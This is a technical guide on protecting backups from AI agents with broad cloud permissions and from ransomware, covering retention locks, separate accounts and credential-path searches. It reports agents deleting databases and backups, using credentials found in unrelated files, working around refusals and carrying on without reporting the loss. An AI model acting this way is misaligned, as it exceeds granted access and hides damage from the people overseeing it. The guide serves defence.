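CISA's advice to small businesses still starts from the original 3-2-1 rule. It also recommends automatic, regular backups, a mix of on-site and remote copies, and protection through physical security, encryption and offline copies. It advises companies to test whether they can quickly restore both all of their data and parts of it. Together, these recommendations cover most of 3-2-1-1-0. The offline copy matters most against an agent, because another remote copy might be accessible with the same login.

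Kutscher recommends making backups immutable and separating backup systems from the company's Active Directory, the Microsoft service many companies use to manage all their staff accounts. If the backup system accepts the network's administrator accounts, an attacker who gains control of one can also administer the backups. In the cloud, the equivalent is a backup account that production roles can't access.

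In a study reported by SecurityBrief Asia, the research firm Omdia defined "absolute immutability" as meaning that nobody can modify or delete backup data, including highly privileged administrators and attackers with stolen credentials. Of the technology leaders in the study, 93% considered this critical for backup storage, but only 16% said their own systems had it. The study was about ransomware, but the definition would also cover an agent with an administrator role.

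### Counting by identity

For agents, a company can restate the rule as a count of the copies that would survive the worst any single identity could do. It can work out this number in three steps:

1. List every identity that can act on any of the copies, including people, programs and agents.
2. For each identity, cross out every copy it could destroy, whether directly, by taking on another role, by using a credential it can read, or by destroying an encryption key.
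3. Count what remains for each identity, and take the lowest count.

The lowest count should be at least one, because a count of zero means one login can destroy every copy. The example company's agent can delete the live database and all 30 snapshots, so its count is zero. If the company adds a copy in an account that production identities cannot administer, the agent can still destroy the other 31 copies, but that one remains. The separate account's administrator can destroy only that copy, so the lowest count becomes one.

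This assumes that no third identity controls both accounts. Many companies have such an identity, often a master account that pays the bills and can close any account under it. The company would have to include that identity in the first step and might find that the count was still zero.

| Arrangement | Meets 3-2-1? | Copies left after the worst identity |
|---|---|---|
| Live database and snapshots in one account and region | No | 0 |
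| The same, plus exports to another region of the same account | Yes | 0 |
| The same, plus a copy in a separate account whose password is in a file the agent can read | Yes | 0 |
| The same, plus a copy in a separate account that uses production's encryption key | Yes | 0 |
| The same, plus a copy in a separate account with its own administrators, passwords and key | Yes | 1 |

Counting copies, media and locations does not distinguish the last four rows. In each of the last three, the separate 10-terabyte copy costs about $500 a month at five cents per gigabyte, and the difference is who holds the passwords and keys.

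A company should check its copies against both the identity count and the older rule, because a copy under a completely separate administrator could still be in the same building as the original, where one fire would destroy both. The identity count also covers only destruction, so a copy that survives may still contain bad data.

### Where the comparison with ransomware holds

The defences against ransomware also work against destructive agents because ransomware attackers and agents can both act through valid credentials. If an attacker can't delete a backup copy with a stolen administrator login, an agent with that administrator's role can't delete it either.

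Adam recommends a common defence, multi-factor authentication (MFA), for accounts that hold cloud backups. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, which helps against a thief who has only a password. It protects poorly against an AI agent, because the agent usually works with a token or a role that the company has already approved and doesn't have to enter a code. MFA doesn't always stop criminals either. In the 2026 survey by Sophos, 97% of the victims whose attackers got in with compromised credentials had MFA in some form, though perhaps not on every system.

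### Where the comparison fails

A ransomware gang wants its victim to know about the attack, because otherwise nobody will pay. An AI agent that destroys data sends no ransom note, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents often carry on working as if nothing had happened. The company has to detect the loss itself, and its restore points may expire in the meantime.

A surviving backup is even more valuable after an agent's mistake than after a ransomware attack, because no one can sell the deleted data back to the company. A gang that encrypts data leaves it in place and can sell the decryption key. Paying is a bad option, but in the 2026 survey nearly half of the victims with encrypted data paid and got data back. If an agent deletes a database and the company's own backups are gone, its only fallback is a copy the provider may have, as it did for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

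Recovering from an agent's mistake may be easier in other respects. A ransomware victim often has to check or rebuild many machines in case the attackers are still inside, and may also have to deal with stolen data. If an agent deletes one database by mistake, the company can revoke the agent's access and restore the database onto machines it still trusts. The survey figures for cost and recovery time are therefore a poor guide to what an agent's mistake would cost.

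The survey's 94% is equally unsuitable as an estimate for agents, because criminals deliberately look for backups and most agents don't. An agent that is only trying to finish its task will probably leave alone a backup unrelated to it, so even imperfect separation should prevent many accidents. But such separation didn't help PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, where the backups disappeared along with the database.

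## Write-once and retention-locked storage, and its gaps

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting data until a set date. This protection is called a retention lock, and its settings specify how long it lasts and who, if anyone, may lift it early. A locked backup can survive even when an agent has permission to delete files in the same account, because the storage service rejects the request. But companies need to check the settings, since many products described as immutable let an administrator turn the lock off.

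Much of the vocabulary comes from financial record-keeping. US regulators require brokers to keep certain records in a form that nobody can alter undetected, which is why cloud providers offer a "compliance mode" and "legal holds". Engineers often call such storage WORM, for "write once, read many".

### One delete request

Suppose the example company exports its database every night to a bucket in Amazon S3, AWS's object storage. It saves each export under the same name and has set the bucket's Object Lock retention period to 30 days. On 20 October, the agent decides that the exports take up too much space and sends a request to delete them.

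AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that Object Lock works only in buckets that keep versions. When a program saves a file under an existing name, S3 stores a new version and keeps the old one, so the company's bucket holds a separate version for each night. Each version has its own ID and its own retain-until date, which S3 calculates by adding 30 days to its creation time, so the export from 1 October is locked until 31 October.

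If the agent's delete request gives only the file's name, S3 reports success but keeps all the exports. It adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version and hides the file from ordinary listings.

If a delete request names a version ID, S3 treats it as a permanent deletion. The agent needs permission to delete versions, which an administrator's role includes. S3 also checks the lock on that version and returns "Access Denied" if the retain-until date is in the future. The agent can't delete the export from 1 October, but it can delete the one from 1 September, whose lock has expired. Overwriting a locked export doesn't destroy it, because S3 saves the new data as another version.

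This outcome depends on the lock's mode. In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked version or shorten its lock, including the root user, who has full control over the AWS account. In governance mode, an identity with a special permission can override the lock by adding a header to the request. The web console adds that header by default, so a person with the permission can delete a locked file without realising they have overridden the lock. An agent using the API has to add the header itself, but this is a small obstacle for an agent that responds to a refusal by trying another command.

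S3 also offers legal holds, which have no end date and last until someone removes them. Any user with permission to manage legal holds can do this, and protection then ends immediately unless the object version also has a retention period. A legal hold suits a lawsuit of unknown length, but it gives little protection against an agent with the same permission.

The newer kind is the event hold, announced on 8 September in AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026). The customer sets a duration, such as 30 days, and the version stays locked while the hold is on. After somebody releases the hold, S3 keeps the version locked for another 30 days. AWS designed this partly for records such as contracts, whose retention period starts when the contract ends, but it's also useful for backups. If an agent released every hold by mistake, staff would have 30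 days to notice before the locks expired. Shortening the duration first would not make them expire sooner, because S3 never moves the retain-until date earlier.

### When each lock becomes final

AWS Backup, a separate service that schedules and stores backups, can lock a whole vault of restore points. It offers the same two modes, but compliance mode starts with a cooling-off period called grace time, during which the customer can still remove the lock. The customer chooses how long this lasts, with a minimum of 72 hours. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains restore points. AWS creates a compliance lock only if the request specifies the number of grace days, so a script that leaves it out creates the weaker governance lock.

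On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a company can set a retention policy on a container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket), test it, and then lock it. According to Microsoft's *Configure immutability policies for containers*, nobody can delete a locked policy or shorten its retention period, although the company can extend the period up to five times. Azure Backup's vaults work similarly. Anyone with the Backup Contributor role can disable a vault's immutability while it is "enabled", but once it is "locked" the setting is irreversible.

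In Google Cloud Storage, a bucket's retention policy similarly sets a minimum age that files must reach before anyone can delete or replace them. Administrators can shorten or remove the policy until somebody locks it, and afterwards they can only lengthen it.

| Lock | Who can lift it early | When it becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Identities with the override permission | Never |
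| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, short of closing the account | As soon as it applies to a version |
| S3 legal hold | Anyone with permission to manage legal holds | Never |
| S3 event hold, compliance mode | Authorised users can release the hold, but the set duration still has to run | The end date becomes fixed on release |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Users with sufficient permissions | Never |
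| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Authorised users during grace time, then nobody | After at least 72 hours |
| Azure container retention policy | Authorised users until somebody locks it, then nobody | When somebody locks it |
| Azure Backup immutable vault | Backup Contributors until somebody locks it, then nobody | When somebody locks it |
| Google Cloud Storage retention policy | Bucket administrators until somebody locks it, then nobody | When somebody locks it |

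A retention lock that can still be removed prevents many accidents and lets a company correct a wrong setting, but production identities must not have permission to remove it.

### What the locks preserved in the Storm-0501 attack

An attack that Microsoft described in August 2025 shows how much this difference matters. Storm-0501, Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from organisations, gained full control of a large enterprise's Azure resources, copied its data and then started deleting it. The group deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points and parts of the backup service.

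Some deletions failed because the victim had protected the data with resource locks and immutability policies. A user with enough permission can remove Azure's resource locks, just as they can remove the deletion protection that AWS offers for databases. The attackers removed several locks and policies and went on deleting. Microsoft doesn't state whether the removed policies had been locked, but they presumably hadn't, because Azure doesn't let anyone delete a locked policy.

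The attackers could not delete the data that other policies still protected, so they encrypted it with a key they had created and then deleted the key. This could also be reversed, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

Microsoft does not report how much data survived or whether the victim restored its systems from it. Microsoft also sells the protections it describes, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but its account includes failures as well as successes and matches the product's documented behaviour. The locks did not prevent the theft, and the group still demanded a ransom.

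### Locks on a company's own servers

Companies that run their own storage can also use locks. Object Lock began at Amazon, but Scality's *S3 object lock* describes it as widely supported in other S3-compatible products. Products differ in who can override governance mode. At AWS, somebody has to grant the override permission, whereas Storj gives it by default to the account owner and to any user with default access to the project (*Object Lock*). A company that moves its backups between services should therefore recheck who can override the lock, even if the mode has the same name.

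An append-only repository works at the level of the backup program. Borg and restic, two widely used open-source programs, can send backups to a server that accepts new ones but doesn't let the sending machine remove old ones. An agent with full control of the database machine can't destroy last week's backups. Somebody still has to prune the repository through a separate login on the backup server. It's safer to prune backups by age than by number, and to do so only after staff have checked that the recent ones look normal.

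The simplest approach on a Linux server is to make the backup files read-only, but this protects them less than it appears to. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested it on a file that an agent uses as its long-term memory. They tried six operations from the agent's ordinary user account under each of five kinds of protection: overwriting the file, adding to it, truncating it, renaming another file over it, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

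| Protection | Operations blocked | Operations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | Overwrite, add, cut short | Replace, delete, restore permission and overwrite |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwrite, add, cut short, restore permission and overwrite | Replace, delete |
| Immutable flag | All six | None |
| AppArmor | All six | None |
| Landlock | All six | None |

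A user who can write to a folder can usually delete or rename a read-only file in it, because Linux treats both actions as changes to the folder. The immutable flag, which is set on the file itself, makes the operating system refuse to edit, delete or rename the file. AppArmor and Landlock instead restrict what a particular program may do.

The three complete protections also blocked legitimate updates. Chen and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because an agent needs to update its memory. It matters much less for backups, since nobody needs to edit a finished one. The company only needs a way to remove the protection when a backup expires.

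Chen and colleagues also tested backups. When the agent's own user account owned the backups, an attack on them left nothing to restore. Backups owned by a separate account survived, and the researchers restored the original file exactly. The agent's files were also fully restored from protected storage after each of eight further corruptions.

These small tests checked whether the operating system blocks particular operations. They don't measure how often agents attempt them. The agent's account had no administrator rights. On Linux, root (the administrator account) can normally clear the immutable flag, so the flag would not protect backups from an agent running as root on the machine that stores them.

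LTO, the most common tape format for backups, has a write-once version that enforces the restriction in hardware. The drive can add data after the last recording but will not overwrite anything, whatever login the server uses. The cartridge can still burn, get lost or be damaged by a strong magnetic field, so the company needs more than one copy.

### Locks that are not yet closed

Most gaps in retention locks come from settings, so a company can close them once it finds them. The most obvious gap is relying on governance mode or an unlocked policy when the agent's role can override it. A company can close this gap by keeping at least one copy under a lock that nobody can override.

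A lock still in its grace time is easy to mistake for a permanent one. AWS Backup reports a vault in compliance mode as "Locked: true" from the start, although anyone with the right permission can still remove the lock during the grace time. A separate field, the lock date, shows when the lock becomes permanent. AWS accepts a grace time of up to 36,500 days, so a typing error could leave the lock removable for a century. It's sensible to test the settings first and then choose the minimum of 72 hours. Staff should also get an alert if anyone changes the lock before it becomes permanent.

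Azure Backup has a similar gap. According to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*, a customer can enable immutability while creating a vault but can't lock it until afterwards, so someone may forget to. A company that creates vaults with an automated script should check afterwards that each one is locked, because an unlocked vault otherwise works normally.

### Backups the lock does not cover

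A default lock applies only to new files, so a company that switches it on today may have years of unlocked backups in the same bucket. Lengthening the default retention period also affects only new files. On the system described in HPE's *Object Lock*, for example, existing files keep their older retention period. The company has to lock its existing backups separately, which S3 customers can do in bulk.

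New files can also be left with too little protection. In S3, a lock set on an individual file overrides the bucket's default, so if a backup job sets a one-day lock, the file is locked for only one day, even if the default is 30. The company can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets a minimum and maximum retention period. On Azure, Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that if a file is uploaded with its own policy, that policy stays unlocked until somebody locks it. If the company hasn't set a default, a file may have no policy.

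A vault's lock may also not cover every kind of backup. Microsoft excludes "operational backups" of files, disks and blobs (Azure's term for stored objects) from its immutable vaults. Azure keeps these backups close to the original data, which makes them quick to restore but easier to lose along with it.

The best remedy for all of these gaps is a regular list of every backup with its lock mode and end date, so that staff can see which backups have no lock. The job that makes the list needs only read permission, and the agent should not be able to edit the list.

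### Locked backups that are hidden or unreadable

Delete markers can make a company think it has lost backups that are still intact. After the agent's request on 20 October, the S3 bucket appears empty, and the agent may truthfully report that the deletion succeeded. A restore program that looks only for current versions will find nothing. Staff who know about versions can list them all, remove the marker and see the latest export again. They should practise this before an emergency, because a company that believes its backups are gone may waste hours, for instance by rebuilding records by hand.

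Losing the encryption key is more serious, since a lock protects the stored bytes but not the key needed to read them. A company can assign the key to separate administrators, turn on a waiting period before deletion and send an alert whenever anyone schedules a key for deletion. On Azure, Microsoft also recommends purge protection, which prevents anyone from skipping the recovery period.

Some customers supply their own encryption key with each request to S3. AWS does not store the key, so it can't recover the data if the customer loses the key. AWS announced that from 6 April 2026 it would disable this option by default on all new buckets, so companies now have to turn it on themselves, and they have little reason to do so for most backups.

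Other changes can delay a restore or expose the data. According to AWS, a user can disable the machine image behind a locked server backup, which prevents restores from it until someone enables the image again. A vault lock also doesn't stop a user from using a different AWS service to share certain disk snapshots with another account or move them to a slower storage tier. The company can deny those permissions to production roles, but the roles that run the backups need some of them.

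### Losing the account or machine under the lock

A lock in compliance mode lasts only as long as the account that contains it. When a customer closes an AWS account with a locked backup vault, AWS suspends the account for 90 days and then deletes the vault's contents, regardless of their retention dates. An unpaid bill can lead to the same result if the provider closes the account.

The remedies are mostly administrative. The company can limit who may close accounts, keep a second payment method on file and send the provider's warnings to a mailbox that several people read. A locked copy with another provider would protect against account closure and against a mistake by the first provider, such as the one that deleted UniSuper's private cloud.

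A company that hosts its own storage has to protect the layers a cloud provider would normally run, including the clock. The store compares each retain-until date with the current time, so if its clock jumps forward by a year, locks may appear to have expired. Some storage systems keep a separate, tamper-resistant clock for this reason. Others should take the time from several trusted sources and raise an alarm if those sources differ.

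A locked object store may itself be a virtual machine, in which case whoever administers the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can delete its virtual disks. The store's compliance mode can't prevent this because the deletion happens beneath it. Similarly, somebody with root access to the physical server can erase the drives. A company can run the store on a dedicated machine with its own administrators and keep the machine's remote-management port off the production network. If it can't, renting locked storage from a provider is probably safer.

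### Locks that run out after the backups stop

A lock protects existing backups but doesn't ensure that new ones are made. Suppose the agent breaks the example company's export job on 2 October. The last good export is from 1 October, and its lock ends on 31 October. If nobody notices the failure by then, the agent can delete the last export during its next clean-up without any rule having been broken.

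A strict lock can itself stop new backups. If an AWS vault lock requires copies to be kept for at least seven days and somebody changes the backup schedule to keep them for three, new backup jobs fail. This is reasonable, since the alternative would be to accept backups that break the rule, but the company gets no new backups until somebody corrects the schedule. Azure's immutable vaults do a little more to keep backups running, since Microsoft includes stopping backups among the operations they block, but they can't help if the agent deletes the server that was going to be backed up.

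The alert for a missing backup has to reach a person well before the newest lock expires. The company can also extend locks automatically. AWS describes a weekly job that lengthens locks about to fall below a minimum remaining time. This job covers only current versions, so it would apparently skip a backup hidden behind a delete marker. An event hold avoids the problem because the retention countdown doesn't start until somebody releases the hold.

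With incremental backups, the lock on a full copy must not expire before the lock on the last backup that depends on it. Suppose a backup program writes a full copy on 1 October, then saves only each night's changes until 30 October, and locks every file for 30 days. The full copy's lock ends on 31 October, but the changes from 30 October stay locked until 29 November. If the agent deletes the full copy between those dates, the locked changes are useless. To prevent this, the full copy has to be locked for 59 days.

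Even when everything runs on time, a lock will preserve a corrupted backup as faithfully as a good one.

### The cost of data that nobody can delete

Locked backups can be expensive. At five cents per gigabyte per month, thirty full exports of 10 terabytes each would cost the example company $15,000 a month, compared with about $650 for its snapshots, and it couldn't delete any of the exports to save money. If it instead locked one full export a week for 30 days and relied on its ordinary snapshots for the days in between, it would hold about five exports at a time, for roughly $2,500 a month.

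Microsoft's Azure Backup lets customers set an immutability period that is independent of the retention in their backup policy, so the lock doesn't have to last as long as the backup. For example, a company could keep its backups for a year but lock each one for only the first 60 days. It could then delete older backups to reduce its storage bill, while an agent that went wrong still couldn't delete any from the last 60 days.

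Mistakes in setting the lock can be far more expensive. AWS sets no upper limit on a retention period in S3. If somebody types 30 years instead of 30 days, a single night's export will cost about $180,000 over its life at the assumed price. After a week, the company would owe almost $1.3 million. Any user with permission to set a retention period in S3 can also lengthen one, so an agent with that permission could make this mistake on backups that were already locked correctly.

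Providers generally can't help a customer delete data once its retention policy is locked. In *how to delete a Immutable blob storage which is delete-protected* (Saini, 2025), a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how to do this, and the accepted answer was to wait until the policy expired. This is frustrating for a customer who made a mistake, but if support staff could remove the lock, anyone who could deceive them could get it removed too.

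It is better to catch the mistake before it becomes permanent. A company can run its settings in governance mode for a month, check the dates on the resulting backups, then switch to compliance mode. AWS's grace time serves the same purpose for vaults. Both S3 and AWS Backup can enforce a maximum retention period, and AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* explains how to apply limits across all of an organisation's accounts. The agent that runs the backups doesn't need permission to change any of these settings.

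### Personal data that the law requires a company to erase

Locks can also conflict with privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company must normally respond within a month. Suppose a customer of the example company asks for this on 5 October. The company can delete her records from the live database that day, but the export from 4 October still contains them, and nobody can remove them until the export's lock ends on 3 November.

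The law has exceptions, for instance where another law requires the company to keep the records, but generally wanting good backups is a weaker reason. Companies usually erase the live data immediately, leave the backups unchanged until they expire, and tell the customer that they do this. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that data may remain in a backup for a while if the company puts it "beyond use", meaning that it doesn't use the data for any other purpose.

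This approach works only if the company can keep erased records from coming back. It should keep a list of erasure requests outside the database, with as little personal detail as possible, and reapply it after every restore. The list also needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

Short locks make the position much easier to defend. With a 30-day lock and prompt deletion afterwards, the customer's data disappears from the backups within about a month of her request, whereas a seven-year lock would keep it there until long after she had left. A maximum retention period also helps, and AWS suggests using one where a company's policies require it to destroy data after a certain time.

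Another solution is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes the records unreadable in every backup at once. This meets the customer's request without changing the lock, but it gives the company thousands of keys that an agent could also destroy. The company would have to protect the keys as carefully as the backups and still be able to delete one at short notice. For most companies, a lock of 30 to 60 days is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

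## Separating backup administration from production identities

A retention lock protects the backups it covers, but somebody still has to choose which backups to lock, look after the encryption key, pay the bill and keep new backups arriving. Anyone with those powers can leave a company without a usable copy while deleting no locked files. Backups are safest when the people and programs that run production have none of these powers.

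No identity that an agent holds, can take on, can create or can find should be able to delete the last good copy. Identities it can find are included because PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, and in the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents sometimes used a superuser's password they had found.

### Who may delete backups, according to two governments

In November 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, which suggests that a backup service should refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts, including administrators and machine identities such as security scanners. An exceptional deletion would need approval through a separate channel that the customer and the service had agreed in advance. The NCSC wrote the principles for ransomware, but an AI agent using a company's role is also a machine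 identity, so the service would refuse its destructive requests too.

This is one of four measures the NCSC suggests for protecting backups from destruction. The others are blocking all deletion until a preset date, keeping deleted backups recoverable for a while, and delaying deletions. A service could therefore follow the principles and still let an administrator delete backups, as long as somebody could reverse the deletion in time.

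The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency updates regularly, sets out security measures at three levels. Its backup rules depend on the type of account.

| Account | Level One | Level Two | Level Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Cannot change or delete backups, or read other accounts' backups | The same | Cannot read even their own backups |
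| Privileged accounts, except backup administrators | No restriction | Cannot change or delete backups, or read other accounts' backups | Cannot read even their own backups |
| Backup administrators | No restriction | No restriction | Cannot change or delete backups during the retention period |

An agent with an administrator role uses a privileged account, so Level One doesn't restrict it. Level Two keeps it away from the backups, and Level Three also protects them if the agent gets the backup administrator's login. The directorate advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight areas of security before moving to the next one. That makes sense for general defence against criminals, but a company that has just given an agent broad permissions has good reason to bring its backups up to Level Three first.

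The Australian rules do not specify whether a production administrator may be able to reset the backup administrator's password. If the production administrator can do this but has no permission to delete backups, a quick check of permissions would show that the company meets Level Two, even though the production administrator could reset the password and then delete everything.

### Searching for a path from the agent to the backups

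A company can find such paths with a simple graph search, which treats identities, secrets and machines as points and follows the connections between them.

1. List every credential the agent has.
2. Add everything those credentials open, such as roles the agent can take on, secrets it can read, machines where it can run commands, accounts whose passwords it can reset and identities it can create.
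3. Do the same for each new item, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
4. Check whether anything on the list can delete backups, shorten their retention, destroy their key, stop new ones or close the account that holds them.

The search ends because a company has a limited number of accounts, secrets and machines. New identities need a special rule, since an agent with permission to create roles could create them forever. If the agent can create a role and give it any permission, the company should treat the agent as already holding every permission in that account.

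If a login requires a password and a code from a phone, the company lists it as within the agent's reach only when the agent can get both. Likewise, if a deletion needs two approvals from a team of three, it is within the agent's reach once the agent can act as any two of them.

The search finds possible paths but doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to take them, so a single command and a chain of five deliberate steps produce the same warning. An agent that makes a mistake will rarely follow a long chain, so it makes sense to remove the short paths first. But a company that wants one copy to survive an agent that works around obstacles has to remove the long paths too.

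The results also depend on how complete the map is. Cloud providers' tools can show which roles may take on which others, but they won't find a password pasted into an old support ticket. The company should therefore search the files, wikis and messages that the agent can read for anything that looks like a credential, and repeat the search whenever it connects the agent to a new tool.

### The example company before and after

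For the example company as it stands, the search ends where it starts, because the agent's administrator role can already delete every copy.

Suppose the company then opens a second cloud account, copies a weekly export there and gives the agent no role in it. The search still finds a way for the agent to reach that account.

| Round | What the agent can now reach | How |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The maintenance role in production | The company gave it this role |
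| 1 | Every server, role and stored secret in production | The role is an administrator |
| 2 | The company's code repository | One of the secrets is a repository token |
| 3 | The deployment pipeline's role in the backup account | The pipeline applies whatever is in the repository, to both accounts |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

A deployment pipeline is a program that installs new code and changes the infrastructure to match the company's configuration files. The company had given its pipeline broad permissions in the backup account so it could create the storage there. An agent that edited the right configuration file could make the pipeline delete the exports, even though no document would list the agent as having access to them.

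In the redesign, the company removes the pipeline's role from the backup account. Two staff members make changes there by hand, from a laptop with no agent on it, using logins that exist only in that account. The company locks the exports in compliance mode for 30 days and encrypts them with a key in the backup account.

The company repeats the search with the agent's production access unchanged. The agent can still reach every production server, the repository and the pipeline, but the pipeline's role now works only in production, and nothing on the list can administer the backup account. The agent could destroy 31 copies, but the company would still have the weekly exports.

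The test deliberately uses the agent's full administrator role. The company should still reduce that role, but its last backup copy shouldn't depend on having done so correctly. The remaining risk is that the agent can stop new copies from arriving by breaking the export job in production.

### A separate account with its own logins and bill

Keeping backups in a second account protects them from an identity that has permissions only in the first. For its backup service, Google Cloud recommends keeping backup vaults in a restricted "hub" project and production in separate "spoke" projects, so that taking over a spoke doesn't automatically give access to the hub. Google also recommends that whoever triggers a backup be unable to delete backups or change how long the vault keeps them.

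Keeping backups in a separate account does not protect them from an identity that has control over both the production and backup accounts. Large AWS customers usually group their accounts in an organisation under a management account. In AWS's reference design, the customer creates a central backup account inside the organisation and delegates backup management to it. This works well against an agent confined to a production account. But AWS normally creates a role in each new member account that gives the management account full control, so an agent that gains access to the management account can also reach the backups.

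Google attaches a lien to any project that holds immutable backups, because deleting the project could otherwise also delete a locked vault inside it. Nobody can delete the project until someone removes the lien, and Google suggests requiring several people to approve the removal.

A company can go further by opening the backup account outside the organisation or with another provider. The account then needs its own sign-in system, payment card and contact address. Separate billing prevents the provider from suspending the backups along with production if the production card is cancelled or an agent runs up an enormous computing bill there.

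With complete separation, the company can lock itself out of its backups. The NCSC warns that an attacker who removes every account with access to the backups doesn't need to delete the data. It recommends agreeing on another way in, such as a separate device or a passphrase that the company stores on paper and reads to the provider over the phone.

### Credentials that can add but not delete

A production system that sends its own backups needs a credential for the backup storage. If that credential is write-only, the system can add new backups but can't delete old ones. The online backup service Tarsnap, for example, lets customers split a key file into separate keys for writing archives, reading them, deleting individual ones or deleting everything, so a server can hold only the write key.

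The storage also has to refuse overwriting or keep earlier versions, since an agent could otherwise replace a good backup with an empty file.

Routine clean-up of old backups leaves a less obvious gap. Colin Percival, Tarsnap's founder, pointed out on its mailing list that an attacker with a write-only key can create archives full of garbage and wait for the customer's rotation to remove the good ones. For example, if a trusted machine keeps only the newest 30 backups, a script in production could upload 30 tiny ones in a minute, and the trusted machine would delete every real backup that night.

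Users of the backup program restic have discussed the same trick. The thread *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?* describes an attacker who adds fake snapshots a few minutes before a monthly clean-up, which then treats the real ones as out of date. An agent could also do this by accident, as the careful agent does when its maintenance snapshots push out older ones.

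For this reason, the NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number of them. *Security considerations in append-only mode*, in the documentation for the related program rustic, gives the same advice and recommends an option that keeps every snapshot from a chosen period.

That still leaves older backups exposed. A user explains in *Security suggestion for append-only servers* that the sending machine can give its snapshots false dates. If the company keeps everything for 30 days and then one backup a month, a fake snapshot dated last March could replace the real one from that month. The user proposes that the server refuse any snapshot dated more than about an hour in the past. A company can avoid the problem today by having the trusted machine record when each backup arrived and prune by that date.

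Write-only keys can also cause problems themselves. *Are key privilege separation and backup rotation compatible?* describes a Tarsnap customer who used a full key on another machine to delete an old test archive. The server's nightly backups then failed, and the repair command needed permissions that the write-only key lacked. Percival's solution was to run the repair elsewhere and copy the resulting files to the server. This takes little work, but a company that doesn't know about it might instead put the full key on the server, which would undo the separation.

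### Pulling backups instead of pushing them

Alternatively, the backup system can connect to production and fetch the data. Production then needs no credential for the backup store, so an agent that searches every production server finds nothing to use against the store. The agent also can't use the backup system's connection to get back into that system.

Google's backup service uses a service agent (an automated Google identity, unrelated to AI agents) that has permissions in the production projects to copy data from them. Google advises customers to keep those permissions to a minimum and check them periodically, because they tend to grow.

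| | Production pushes | The backup system pulls |
|---|---|---|
| What production holds | A credential for the backup store | Nothing for the backup store |
| Worst use by an agent in production | Flooding the store with fake backups, or deleting real ones if the credential allows it | Blocking the connection or supplying bad data |
| Worst result if someone takes over the backup system | Loss or theft of the backups | The same, plus access to live production data |

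A pull design makes the backup system a more attractive target for thieves. It can also expose passwords to an agent. If the backup system logs in to a production server with a password, an agent that controls the server may be able to record it. The damage is limited if the password gives only read access to that one server, but serious if the company also uses it for the backup system.

Making a backup requires only read access to production, but restoring one requires write access. The company should keep these permissions separate and enable write access only during a restore. Otherwise, a fault in the backup system could overwrite the live database.

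Pushing backups with a write-only credential is usually simpler than pulling them, and it is good enough for most companies if the receiving side has a retention lock. Pulling is better when production has many servers and the company can't be sure what is stored on each one.

### Deny rules and separate keys

Companies that can't move all their backups to another account, or that want to protect the nightly snapshots that stay in the original account, can use organisation-wide deny rules. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes rules that set the maximum permissions for every user and role in a member account, including its root user. If such a rule forbids deleting snapshots, the example company's agent can't delete them, even with an administrator role.

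The rules don't apply to the management account, so they don't protect a company whose only agent runs there. They also don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer, or to identities from outside the organisation.

Exceptions to a ban on deleting backups need particular care. On its storage blog, AWS offers sample rules that stop everyone except roles whose names begin with a set prefix from deleting restore points. The exception applies in every account, so an agent with permission to create roles could create one with a matching name and use it to delete the backups. A company using these rules can prevent this by limiting the exception to one exact role in one account and forbidding production identities from creating or changing that role.

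The samples cover only AWS Backup commands. The example company's database service takes the nightly snapshots, so the company would also have to add that service's delete commands. The samples also leave out the command that removes a governance-mode lock from a vault.

The backup account should also hold the encryption keys, and each copy should be re-encrypted with that account's key on arrival so that it no longer depends on production's key. According to AWS, its logically air-gapped vaults (locked vaults that a customer can share with other accounts for restores) use a key that AWS owns unless the customer supplies one. The default suits a company that is mostly worried about its own agent, because no customer identity can delete AWS's key. A company that manages its own key can follow the NCSC's suggestion to print a master key as text or a QR code and keep it in a safe.

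### Approval by several people

Microsoft and Amazon both let a customer require a second person's approval, Microsoft mainly to guard against the destruction of backups and Amazon to control access to them after a disaster.

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a separate object, the Resource Guard, which belongs to a security administrator. The backup administrator runs the vault but has no authority over the guard. To perform a protected operation, such as shortening retention, the backup administrator requests a temporary role on the guard and loses it afterward. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that without this arrangement, one backup administrator can stop a backup and delete its data immediately.

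The customer has to check which operations the guard covers. Only two are always covered: switching off soft delete or other security features, and removing the guard's own protection. Coverage is optional for deleting backup data, reducing retention and disabling immutability, and if the customer excludes one of these operations, the exclusion applies to every vault that uses the guard.

Another weakness is that the temporary role allows any protected operation until the security administrator withdraws it or it expires. If a backup administrator requests the role to remove one old server's backups, an agent running under the same login could delete other backups while the role is active. The company should grant the role for minutes, not days. It should also grant only the narrowest role, because Microsoft warns that broader ones allow someone to delete the guard.

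Microsoft rates the guard's isolation from the vault as lowest when both are in the same subscription (roughly equivalent to an AWS account), higher when they are in separate subscriptions, and highest when they are in separate tenants, which have their own user directories. It recommends a separate tenant because a subscription's owner might otherwise be able to disable the controls.

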